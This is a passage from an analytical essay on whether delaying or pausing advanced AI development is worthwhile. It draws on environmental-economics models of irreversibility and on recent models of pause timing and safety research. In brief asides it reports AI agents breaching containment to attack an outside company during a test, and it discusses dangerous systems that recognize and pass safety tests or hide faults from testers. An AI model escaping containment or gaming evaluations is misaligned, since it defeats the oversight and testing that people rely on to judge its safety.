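The advantage of waiting shrinks quickly when the complications occur together. Suppose waiting has an even chance of revealing the truth and a 20% chance of becoming permanent, and causes an extra loss of 10. Any one of these alone would leave waiting clearly better than launching. Together, they reduce the value of waiting to (0.8 × 50) − 10 = 30, the same as the value of launching. Showing that each objection to a delay is too weak on its own therefore doesn't show that the delay is worthwhile.

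The complications also interact, because a developer that can no longer launch has no use for what it learned, and being able to launch is worth less if it has learned nothing. With a 50% chance of learning the truth and no extra loss, the highest acceptable *s* falls from 62.5% to 40%.

One can also read *q* as the probability that a safety test catches a bad system, assuming the test never rejects a good one. A developer that launches whatever passes gets the full 80 from good systems and loses 60 × (1 − *q*) from bad ones that pass, which again comes to 20 + 60*q*. A system that can hide its faults from testers lowers *q*, however long testing lasts.

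False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. If the test rejects a good system with probability *f*, and the developer follows the result, that value falls by 80*f*. When *q* is one half, a false-alarm rate of 25% is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. The developer might never discover these errors of excessive caution, because it would not launch the systems the test had wrongly rejected.

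Waiting can also make the launch itself safer, which is the gain the earlier inequality measured. In the example, each percentage point cut from the chance of disaster adds 4 units to the average value of a launch. If safety work during the wait lowered that chance from 20% to below 17.5%, waiting would be the better choice even if the developer still could not tell whether its system was one of the bad ones.

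The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often reduces total benefits gradually and sometimes means missing a window of opportunity. A missed window counts toward *L* if it removes part of the value and toward *s* if it removes all of it.

The example shows that the value of waiting depends heavily on how much we would learn during a delay, what we would lose by waiting, and whether the delay would end. It doesn't estimate any of these for a real delay.

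### If people can undo the launch

So far nobody could do anything about a bad launch. Suppose instead that the developer can notice that the system is bad and withdraw it, with a total loss of 50 rather than 300. Launching now is then worth

10 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 50) = 80.

Launching now is then worth as much as waiting for full information. The developer learns from launching and keeps the 10 it would have given up by waiting, but it loses 10 on average because some launches are bad and must be undone. If undoing a bad launch meant a smaller loss, launching now would be better than even a perfectly informative wait.

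Launching now is better in more cases when waiting is less informative. If waiting has only an even chance of revealing the truth, it is worth 50, and launching now is better as long as the total loss from a bad launch is less than 200.

Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Soares on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other is about the size of this loss, and both sides could accept the reasoning about option value. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the loss nearer to 50 than to 300 for most systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares would count everything as lost if the first system able to kill everyone turned out badly.

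The example treats noticing a loss and withdrawing the system as one step, but a real developer has to notice the loss in time to limit it. If the developer notices only after the full loss of 300 has occurred, the ability to withdraw the system adds nothing to the value of launching now.

### Restrictions can be hard to undo too

In the example, the developer commits itself by launching and can still decide later if it waits. But a restriction can also be a commitment, and when it is, the option-value argument is a reason not to adopt it too soon.

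Pindyck (2001) studies this problem for pollution in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. Cutting emissions has a "sunk cost", the unrecoverable spending that Sunstein also pointed out, and a "sunk benefit", the lasting damage it prevents. Comparing only the average costs and benefits of acting now overlooks both. Leaving out the sunk cost makes early action look better than it is, and leaving out the sunk benefit makes it look worse.

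In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can end a source of pollution either now or in ten years. The source emits 300,000 tons a year, and ending the emissions costs an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year for the first ten years, then either $10 or $30 a year permanently, with equal probability. The stock of pollution decays by 2% a year, and the government discounts future money at 4% a year.

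Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, acting now is worthwhile because spending $2 billion prevents $2.5 billion in damage. But if the government waits and the damage falls to $10, the policy would not be worth its cost, and the government can save the $2 billion. Pindyck compares the cost of acting now rather than waiting with the benefit of preventing extra pollution, then changes one assumption at a time.

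| Case | Cost of acting now ($bn) | Benefit of acting now ($bn) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution decays at 1% a year | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Future damage is $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Government can recover 90% of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

Under the original assumptions, waiting is better by only $87 million. Acting now becomes better if the pollution is more persistent, as one would expect from the argument from irreversible harm. It also becomes better if the government can largely undo the policy, because it can then cancel the policy and recover most of the money if the damage turns out to be low.

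More surprisingly, widening the range of possible damage strengthens the argument for waiting, even though the worst outcome is now $40 of damage rather than $30. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". If the damage proves high, the government ends up adopting the policy whether it acted early or waited, so making that outcome worse while keeping the average the same does not change the comparison. The comparison depends on how much the government would regret its spending if the pollution proved harmless.

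In the launch example, only the bad outcome made waiting valuable, but here the commitment is a restriction, so only the good outcome does. In both cases, information is worth waiting for when it would make people regret the commitment.

In the case of AI, a moratorium corresponds to Pindyck's pollution policy, and "waiting" means letting development continue while governments learn more. Option value is therefore some reason to postpone a moratorium, especially one that would be hard to reverse, but much less reason to postpone a pause that governments could easily lift. This gives supporters of a pause good reason to design it so that it can end. Losses that lifting the pause would not reverse, such as deaths in the meantime, still count against it.

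An earlier paper, *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998), models a government that can act at any time while the damage from pollution drifts unpredictably up and down. In one example, if there were no uncertainty, the government should end the pollution once the damage reached $16 a ton. If the damage fluctuates by about 20% a year, the government should wait until it reaches $32, and with fluctuations of 40%, until it reaches nearly $60. In this framework, more uncertainty always means a later policy.

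Pindyck's reason is that adopting the policy commits society to lower emissions for the whole future, while waiting another month adds only one month's emissions. This reasoning assumes that all the costs of a policy are sunk, which he says may be extreme.

### Which irreversibility is stronger?

Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, object that only the irreversibility of policy had a real effect in earlier models. Their model includes the irreversibility of pollution as well. Emissions help to produce goods but add to a stock of pollution whose future harm is uncertain. Cutting emissions cannot remove that stock quickly, because emissions cannot fall below zero. The government can pay once for a clean-up that lowers the stock to the level it wants. The cost rises with the amount of pollution, and the government cannot recover the money.

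When only the irreversibility of pollution is considered, uncertainty calls for less pollution, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry would predict. When the clean-up is added, the answer depends on its price. The economy should pollute more than a planner who ignored both irreversibilities would recommend if cleaning up is cheap, because it can afford to do so later, and less if cleaning up is expensive. The two effects cancel at a price of around 10 in the model's units. Pommeret and Prieur take their main estimate, 27.28, from a climate model's figure in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide. At that price the irreversibility of pollution outweighs the other effect, and a planner who ignored both would allow too much pollution.

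In the same solution, greater uncertainty also means that the government should adopt the clean-up later, for a given amount of pollution. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason both to limit the risky activity and to delay the expensive remedy, so the advice can't be summed up as "more caution" or "less caution".

Pommeret and Prieur allow the government only one clean-up, and they expect their result would be weaker if the government could repeat the policy. But their finding about price fits the earlier discussion of correction. A society with a cheap and reliable remedy can accept more haste than one whose remedy is expensive.

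Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, had already described the tension between the two effects. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage is severe and permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the damage is small and the equipment is wasted. Pommeret and Prieur report that in Kolstad's analysis the balance depends partly on how fast the pollution decays and how fast the control equipment wears out. If the equipment is very durable, the prospect of learning can favour less control now.

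According to Pommeret and Prieur, Kolstad also ran simulations in which the limit on reversing emissions never took effect, because nobody in the simulated economy wanted to push emissions below zero, even after bad news. The irreversibility of pollution then had no influence, and uncertainty favoured weaker controls. Irreversibility is not a reason for caution if people would not want to reverse an act further than they can. After a catastrophic AI launch, however, any survivors would want to reverse it completely.

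### When the prospect of learning favours going ahead

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result covers all-or-nothing choices and choices whose benefits rise in proportion to how much one does. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews a long disagreement about whether the result also covers choices of degree, such as how much to emit, when each additional unit brings a smaller benefit.

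Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, give the best-known reason for doubt. They imagine a society that consumes a useful substance over two periods. The substance may be toxic, and any harm appears in the second period and depends on the total consumed. The society receives some scientific evidence about the toxicity before choosing how much to consume in the second period. They ask whether the prospect of better evidence should make the society consume less in the first period.

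They find two effects that pull in opposite directions. A society that expects to learn can adapt later, a strategy they call "learn then act", which makes sacrifices today less urgent. But a society that plans to adapt will consume a lot if the news is good and little if it is bad, so its future consumption is more uncertain today. That can be a reason to consume less now and leave more room for consumption later.

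People's attitudes to risk determine which effect is stronger. Let *v* be the value they place on a given level of consumption. Absolute risk aversion, −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how much more they save when their future income becomes riskier. The prospect of learning reduces consumption today only if prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion.

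This condition is simple for a standard family of functions, those with constant relative risk aversion *γ*. People with such a function dislike a gamble over a given percentage of their consumption equally whether they are rich or poor. At consumption level *x*, their risk aversion is *γ*/*x* and their prudence is (*γ* + 1)/*x*, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion only when *γ* is below 1. When *γ* is exactly 1, the prospect of learning doesn't change how much of the possibly toxic substance they consume now, and when *γ* is above 1, it leads them to consume more. Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as "quite restrictive but plausible" and find that the comparison is much the same with or without an irreversibility constraint.

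Narain and colleagues think the original result holds more widely than this suggests. They argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prospect of learning can favour caution even where the condition fails. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because the theorem that Gollier and colleagues rely on concerns every possible improvement in information, and a particular improvement might still favour caution when others would not.

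Narain and colleagues accept some exceptions, including one about saving. A person divides their wealth over three periods and learns before the second decision how well savings will pay in the third. Saving more at the start keeps more options open. Someone who does not mind uneven consumption will save more if they expect to learn, but someone who wants steady consumption will save less, because learning will make the later periods better and they want some of that gain now. In simulations that separate the wish for steady consumption from the dislike of risk, only the first produces the exception.

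In another of their examples, a firm has to choose its machinery before it knows the price of its product, and it hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, a small stock of machinery is the more flexible choice because it lets the firm produce the widest range of output. If they can't, a large stock is more flexible, so the firm that builds more may be the one that keeps its options open. This supports Croy's complaint that people need a forecast to know which options are worth having.

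According to a general test in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a related discussion paper, learning favours the flexible choice if information is worth more to someone with more flexibility. The launch example clearly passes this test, since knowing the truth is worth 60 to a developer who can still choose and nothing to one who cannot.

Elsewhere Gollier and Treich conclude that the economic case for preserving more flexibility under greater uncertainty is weak because other effects interfere. One is the wish to leave more wealth to the future when it is more uncertain. Someone could use that to argue for developing a beneficial technology sooner, much as Wildavsky argued that a richer society copes better with surprises.

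### From pollution to extinction

Launching a system that might cause extinction is nearly an all-or-nothing choice, closer to Henry's road than to a gradually rising stock of pollution. The exceptions that arise for choices of degree therefore do not automatically apply. Those exceptions also depend on people being able to adjust afterwards. In the model of Gollier and colleagues, a society that has consumed too much can compensate by consuming less in the next period. People can do this with greenhouse gases, at least in part, but not after human extinction.

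Pindyck's argument for postponing a policy weakens for a similar reason. It assumes that each month of inaction does only a little more damage. With AI, another month of development might do no damage, or it might produce a system that makes later action impossible. If danger builds up in small steps, as Barak and Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the comparison with pollution fits better.

The pollution models also assume that learning is easy. In Pindyck's model, the government learns the true damage as time passes, whether or not it has restricted emissions, and it is still there to respond. Neither condition is assured for AI. Some knowledge about advanced systems may come only from building them, which reduces what people can learn during a pause. Nobody could learn from a terminal disaster, as Bostrom noted.

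The irreversibility in Pommeret and Prieur's model is a limit on how fast people can reduce pollution, and they say explicitly that it has nothing to do with catastrophic damage. Their estimate of which irreversibility is stronger therefore applies to carbon dioxide at a particular price, and we cannot use the number for AI.

Pindyck describes a pollution model by Urvashi Narain and Anthony Fisher in which a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently reduce everyone's welfare to zero. More pollution makes the disaster more likely. Pindyck reports that this kind of uncertainty has a very limited effect because it only raises the effective discount rate. If the government already discounts the future at 4% a year, a 1% annual chance of disaster raises the rate to 5%, so a dollar of benefit fifty years away is worth about 8 cents today instead of 14.

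Extinction matters so little in these models largely because they discount the distant future heavily, even before they account for any catastrophe. At 4% a year, benefits more than a century away make up less than 2% of the value of a steady stream. Extinction is then little worse than losing the next hundred years of benefits. A model that gave later generations more weight would lead to a different conclusion, even with extinction just as irreversible, so the disagreement is about ethics rather than option value.

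The sunk costs of a restriction do carry over from pollution to AI, since a moratorium has ordinary costs whatever danger it guards against. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, by Martimort and Guillouet, presents a model closer to the AI case on both counts. In the model, anyone who starts using a risky technology faces the possibility of an irreversible catastrophe. Martimort and Guillouet define the precautionary principle as a cap on the technology that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, and they examine when such a cap is worth having. While the cap lasts, a government cannot relax it in response to good news, so it loses some of the flexibility that makes waiting valuable. Defenders of a rigid cap need a further reason for it, such as a fear that a government free to relax the cap would do so too soon.

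## When does waiting buy the knowledge or safety it is meant to buy?

The fourth premise of the correctability reply is that a delay teaches people about the danger or reduces it. Economists have recently modelled both kinds of gain for AI. They disagree about where the knowledge comes from, which largely explains why some recommend going slowly and others going fast.

### Learning by waiting

People learn by waiting when they find out more about a technology as time passes, without extending its use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that all learning happens this way. In their model, every sector of an economy uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses that eventually lead to a disaster, such as a wave of AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. The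 sectors using the technology then suffer, and some can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it was clear that the models harmed students' learning.

Each month without a disaster is a reason to be slightly more confident that none is coming. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, and that if it is, there is a 10% chance each year that the harm will become apparent. After ten years with no sign of harm, the chance that the technology is harmful has fallen to about 8%.

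A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain from using it exceeds

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the lasting loss from being stuck with a harmful technology).

Here *μ* is the current chance that the technology is harmful, *λ* is the rate at which a harmful technology reveals itself, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. As time passes, *μ* falls and the gain grows, so more sectors adopt, starting with those that have the least to lose. It is usually best to adopt slowly at first and speed up once people are fairly sure there will be no disaster.

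Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when misused, so a sector that cannot stop using it faces a loss that grows every year. At a 5% discount rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2% a year has a present value of about 33 times its first-year size. If the loss grows by 4% a year, its present value is 100 times its first-year size. With a delay, people lose only the benefits they would have had in the meantime. Someone who expects AI to bring enormous benefits may therefore have a stronger reason to wait, if those benefits are still available afterwards.

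These results depend on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption partly for simplicity, and they defend it by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for disinformation, because researchers can study what a language model writes before millions of people use it, but much less plausible for a system that nobody has built. If governments banned the training of more powerful models for ten years, the absence of a disaster in that time would be almost no evidence about whether those models were safe.

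Whether people learn by waiting depends partly on what they are delaying. A developer that has finished a system but not launched it can study the system while it waits, but one that delays building the system may have nothing to examine.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only by using the technology (learning by doing). In his model, a regulator chooses how widely people may use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator discovers this after the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so the regulator learns nothing if nobody adopts it.

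Suppose in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, does damage of 4. Both periods count equally. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would allow AI only if the chance of harm was below 25%.

If the regulator can withdraw AI later, it should accept a higher risk than this. At a 40% chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.6 on average in the first period. In the second, the regulator withdraws AI if it has proved harmful and keeps it otherwise, which is worth 0.6 on average. The information therefore just pays for the expected loss, and at any risk below 40% the regulator should let everyone adopt at once. (The general formula printed in Gans's manuscript has a minus sign where his own derivation gives a plus. The 40% comes from the derivation.)

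If adoption is irreversible, caution is again warranted. At a 20% chance of harm, the regulator should let about two thirds of the economy adopt AI in the first period, and the rest in the second if no harm has appeared. Immediate full adoption is best only if the chance of harm is below about 14%. But some early adoption can be worthwhile even when that chance is slightly above 25%, because it helps show whether AI is harmful.

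Gans is mainly thinking of job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which he compares to the harms of earlier information technology. His assumption is reasonable for these harms, since it is hard to discover how AI affects employment before employers use it. But in his model the regulator always survives to use what it has learned. After an existential catastrophe there would be no second period, so his argument for speed does not extend to errors of haste that make correction impossible. People could still learn by using weaker systems, if those systems are a good guide to stronger ones.

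Gans also argues that regulators who allow rapid adoption need ways to limit harms that emerge afterwards, while those who choose delay need to make sure that the learning takes place. A moratorium that funds no research and gives nobody access to the systems could fail to produce that learning, even if Acemoglu and Lensman are right that it is possible without adoption.

### A cap that moves with the evidence

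People probably learn about real technologies in both ways, and sometimes only through the two combined. An AI tutor might have a side effect that appears only after many children have used it for years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning in a model where a firm chooses the level of a technology in each period, meaning how far to develop or deploy it. The firm can never lower the level. People learn more as the level rises and as time passes. Raising the level risks committing society to a dangerous technology, while waiting postpones the benefits of a good one.

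A regulator trying to control the firm faces two difficulties. The firm may know more about the technology than the regulator does. It may also be too willing to take risks, because it keeps a large share of the gains from success or bears only part of the harm from failure. The regulator doesn't know how much more the firm knows or how far its interests differ from society's.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a "speed limit" gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. In each period, the regulator sets a maximum level for the technology, and it raises this maximum as the evidence allows. The maximum is the level the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself.

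No tax or rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by making every decision itself. The regulator can't rule out that the firm knows nothing it doesn't already know, and in that case this result is the best it can hope for.

The speed limit also never delivers less on average than the regulator's own choice would. If the firm goes up to the limit, it does exactly what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it may have seen bad evidence, or it may want to keep the level low in case bad evidence arrives later. Because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also strong enough for society. The regulator therefore only has to stop the firm from exceeding the limit, and can leave it free to go more slowly.

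This limit moves when the regulator learns something, unlike the rigid cap that Martimort and Guillouet studied. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with the best guarantee, only this one never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later, so a government can make it credible without binding itself in advance.

The "worst case" in this theorem concerns what the firm knows and wants, not how dangerous the technology is. The regulator must still estimate the danger to decide where to set the limit, and two regulators who accept the theorem could set very different limits if their estimates differ. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also mostly leave aside safety research, though they show that their result still holds if a dangerous technology can become safe over time.

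In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that in hindsight the call "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

The second reason bears directly on the fourth premise. Researchers in 2023 could not have studied the agents of 2026, so a pause then would have postponed some of the most useful lessons. The first reason is weaker. Even if the chance of disaster had been 5%, we would most likely have seen the same harmless outcome, and nobody would be writing a retrospective after a disaster. Their article is also dated 2 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The letter proposed that developers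 spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, but nobody can observe what they would have done with the time.

### Turning time into safety

A delay can also be worthwhile if people use it to make the technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies how much safety research would have to achieve to justify a delay. In Gan's model, an AI developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and doing safety research. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

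Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. This hazard has two sources, which match the earlier distinction between state risk and step risk. "State hazard" comes from operating a model of a given ability, and "step hazard" comes from advancing to a stronger one. So the state risk here comes from AI itself, not from outside dangers such as asteroids.

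Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × *e*^(−*S*).

Each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard of the current model and every later one. The productivity of safety research is how fast *S* grows for a given effort, and a regulator has to write the rules without knowing that rate.

Gan asks when the regulator can guarantee both that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a set number of months late. The limit on delay is meant to keep a rival from overtaking. His main example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed ways to slow AI development. It covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual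 tasks. In the example, this period takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The ceiling is a total hazard of about 5% a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies.

The minimum requirement follows from a short calculation:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times.
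- If the developer used all its computing power for safety, and research was as productive as the example implies, each halving would take 2.9 months.
- The developer would therefore need at least 17.2 months of research, and it has 30 (the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay).

Both promises can still hold if research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as assumed. Below that, the regulator cannot keep both under any policy and would have to accept more danger or more delay.

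Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed figure. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the pace of development that would have required half of it a year earlier requires only an eighth, and the developer puts the rest into safety. Between 57% and 69%, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor shown that there isn't one.

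At the 69% level, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The 75% figure for full speed assumes the higher, original productivity, so the comparison, if anything, understates the policy's benefit. Customers get no service until month 30, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the original figure, a different version of the policy would reduce that loss to 4.1%, with the same 8% chance of catastrophe.

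The 8% is specific to this policy, and the two promises do not guarantee it. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would keep both promises and still run a 77% risk. A limit on the total danger would control it better, and Gan notes that the same arithmetic would apply to such a limit.

### Where the productivity figure comes from

These numbers rest on forecasters' judgements, not measurements. The AI Futures Project guessed that a system of outside assessors and government risk limits would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to produce the same reduction, a month of safety research at the usual effort would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The example isn't evidence that waiting makes AI safer, because it starts from a judgement that it would. It shows what follows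 if that judgement is roughly right, and how wrong the judgement could be before the promises fail.

Other forecasters put the risk much lower than 75%. Gan cites a group that estimated a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%. If the starting risk is lower and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity stays the same.

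A more important assumption in the main example is that what researchers learn from early models applies fully to later ones. If half that knowledge stops being useful by the time the strongest model arrives, learning first and developing later works only if research is more productive than the forecasters' figures imply. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems will hold for systems that could take over, so in Gan's terms they expect much of the early knowledge to be lost.

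Slowing down can make things worse if safety research achieves nothing. Gan considers a rule that leaves only 7.7% of computing power for making models more capable, which stretches the 18 months to 30. The developer takes the same steps, so the step hazard is unchanged, but it spends longer operating each dangerous model. If the research is unproductive, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

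That result depends on existing models being dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which studies why rival firms find it hard to stop, instead assumes that all the danger comes from developing the technology further. If that is right, a developer that stops is safe from then on, and a pause adds no danger from AI itself.

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with earlier ones. Gan regards this as a reason for optimism, but one that doesn't give regulators a number they can use.

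The 2026 incidents don't provide the number either. OpenAI paused training again in September, so its safety work in August evidently didn't solve the problem, but nobody knows how many other failures that work prevented. Better evidence would come from comparing how often models of similar ability fail before and after a given amount of safety work, and then checking whether the improvement holds in stronger models.

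### The best moment for a pause

If a developer can afford only one pause, it has to decide when to take it. Gan starts with a simple case in which the developer resumes its old path after the pause. One more month of pause then reduces the total hazard by approximately

*mA* − *w*,

where *m* is the share of later hazard that a month of research removes, *A* is the total hazard still to come, and *w* is the hazard of standing still for that month. At the start of the 18 months, almost all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly harmless, so a month of pause saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. The saving shrinks as the developer advances, because less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent and the model it is holding becomes more dangerous. After about month 16, pausing does more harm than good.

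Bostrom reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In a more detailed version of his timing model, he divides the wait into the time before a system capable of superintelligence exists and any pause between building it and launching it fully. Before the system exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, and they don't yet know which designs will matter. Once they have it, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for the ways it fails and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

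He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps another year. After that, he expects progress to slow to about the rate before the system existed, and to become very slow after several more years. For many initial levels of risk, the best pause in his model therefore begins when the system is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years.

An invented example shows why the pause is short. Suppose the risk of launching is 20%, and each month of waiting reduces the value of a successful launch by 0.3%, through deaths and postponed benefits. If a month of research removes a tenth of the risk, the risk falls by two percentage points and the wait is well worth it. Later, when the risk is down to 5% and a month of research removes only a fiftieth of it, the risk falls by just 0.1 points and the developer should launch.

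In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to speed up development before a pause, so the windfall arrives sooner and the total wait stays tolerable. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause when it would help.

The two recommendations differ largely because Gan and Bostrom make different assumptions about late safety work. In Gan's basic case, a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage, and early knowledge keeps its full value. Bostrom expects research to become much more productive once the real system is available. Gan tests this idea by varying both basic-case assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its research effort into safety. Without a pause, the risk is 75% in every row.

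| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

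Even if late research is three times as productive, a later pause is clearly better only if early knowledge also loses much of its value. Even then, it lowers the risk by just three points. The most important difference in the table is whether knowledge lasts.

Gan's model weighs so strongly against late pauses because he assumes that a finished system is dangerous even while it is being held. By the end of the 18 months at full speed, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so holding the system for one month would carry a risk of catastrophe of more than 40%. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, and the reasons against holding a finished system are ordinary deaths, other dangers in the world and impatience. The two models therefore also differ on whether people can safely keep a very capable system while they study it.

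The July attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for Gan's view, since the agents reached an outside company during a test. Studying a capable system under controlled conditions, as Bostrom proposes, is safe only if the controls work. But researchers also got a detailed record of how such agents behave, which they could not have got from weaker systems. A late pause would carry the same risk and offer the same kind of knowledge, and its value depends on whether containment improves faster than the systems do.

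A regulator that sets a monthly ceiling has a further reason not to start the pause too late, because learning after a breach can't undo it. With a ceiling of 15% a month and the assumptions in the last row of the table, Gan finds that a 12-month pause satisfies both promises only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before month 13.5, the research is still too unproductive to protect the final models, and after month 15.8 the developer has already exceeded the ceiling.

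The effect of a pause also depends on whether computing power keeps growing during it. If it does, the developer can advance very quickly afterwards. In Gan's example this helps, because the developer spends less time with each dangerous model, and a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five points even if nobody learns anything. But Gan assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard per month. If fast progress is more dangerous than that, the rush after the pause could cancel the benefit. Bostrom also lists this problem among the ways a pause can backfire.

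### Letting the evidence set the length

A developer doesn't have to fix the length of the pause in advance. In another of Bostrom's models, the developer doesn't know how dangerous its finished system is. The initial risk of catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Safety work gradually reduces the risk, and the developer tests the system each time the risk has fallen by a fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its current chance of causing catastrophe.

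Before the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 40%. The developer's estimate falls to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. With a few such results, the developer can distinguish a terrible system from one that may be acceptable, but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

The best plan is then to base the launch date on test results. The developer launches fairly soon if the system keeps passing and continues working on it if it keeps failing. Bostrom finds that the tests help in all his scenarios, sometimes because the developer launches earlier and sometimes because it launches a safer system. Like the limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, this plan makes a delay more useful than a fixed date would, because the length of the delay depends on what people learn.

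The plan fails if a dangerous system can recognize the tests and pass them. Bostrom adds that the tests are valuable only if those in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A developer that has promised investors a launch date may run every test and learn a great deal, but still not delay the launch.

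## Are deaths during a delay a recoverable cost?

The second premise of the correctability reply is that a delay does only limited harm. This is plausible for humanity as a whole, but not for the people who die during the delay. If a cure for heart failure arrives in 2040 rather than 2035, civilisation will probably be in much the same position by 2100, but someone who dies of heart failure in 2037 can't benefit from the later cure.

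According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die each day. At that rate, about 310 million people die in five years. He thinks a superintelligence that worked as intended could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

Almost all of the permanent loss falls on the 4% or so of people who die during the delay. Someone who is 30 when it begins and 35 when it ends misses five years of better health, but if the new treatments restore youth, as Bostrom hopes, they will reverse the ageing from those years.

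Deaths during a delay are an irrecoverable but limited cost. On the person-affecting view, though, an AI catastrophe is the same kind of loss, because it also consists of the deaths of people who already exist. Extinction is worse because it kills more of them, and sooner. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that 4% of people would die during a five-year wait. Waiting then improves the average person's chance of being alive after the launch only if the risk falls below about 17%.

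### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises average remaining life when

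(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The limit would still be 90% if people could expect 400 years after a successful launch instead of 1,400. A limit this high does depend on medicine defeating ageing. Bostrom also considers a launch that adds only 20 years to the average life, for a total of 60, and the limit then drops to 33%. If each year after that launch were also twice as good as a year now, the limit would be 67%.

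The 97% limit comes from a comparison with never launching. Someone who could make the system safer by waiting a year would have no reason to accept such a risk today. The calculation also gives a small chance of 1,400 years the same value as a guarantee of the average number of years that chance would yield, and it doesn't account for who gets them.

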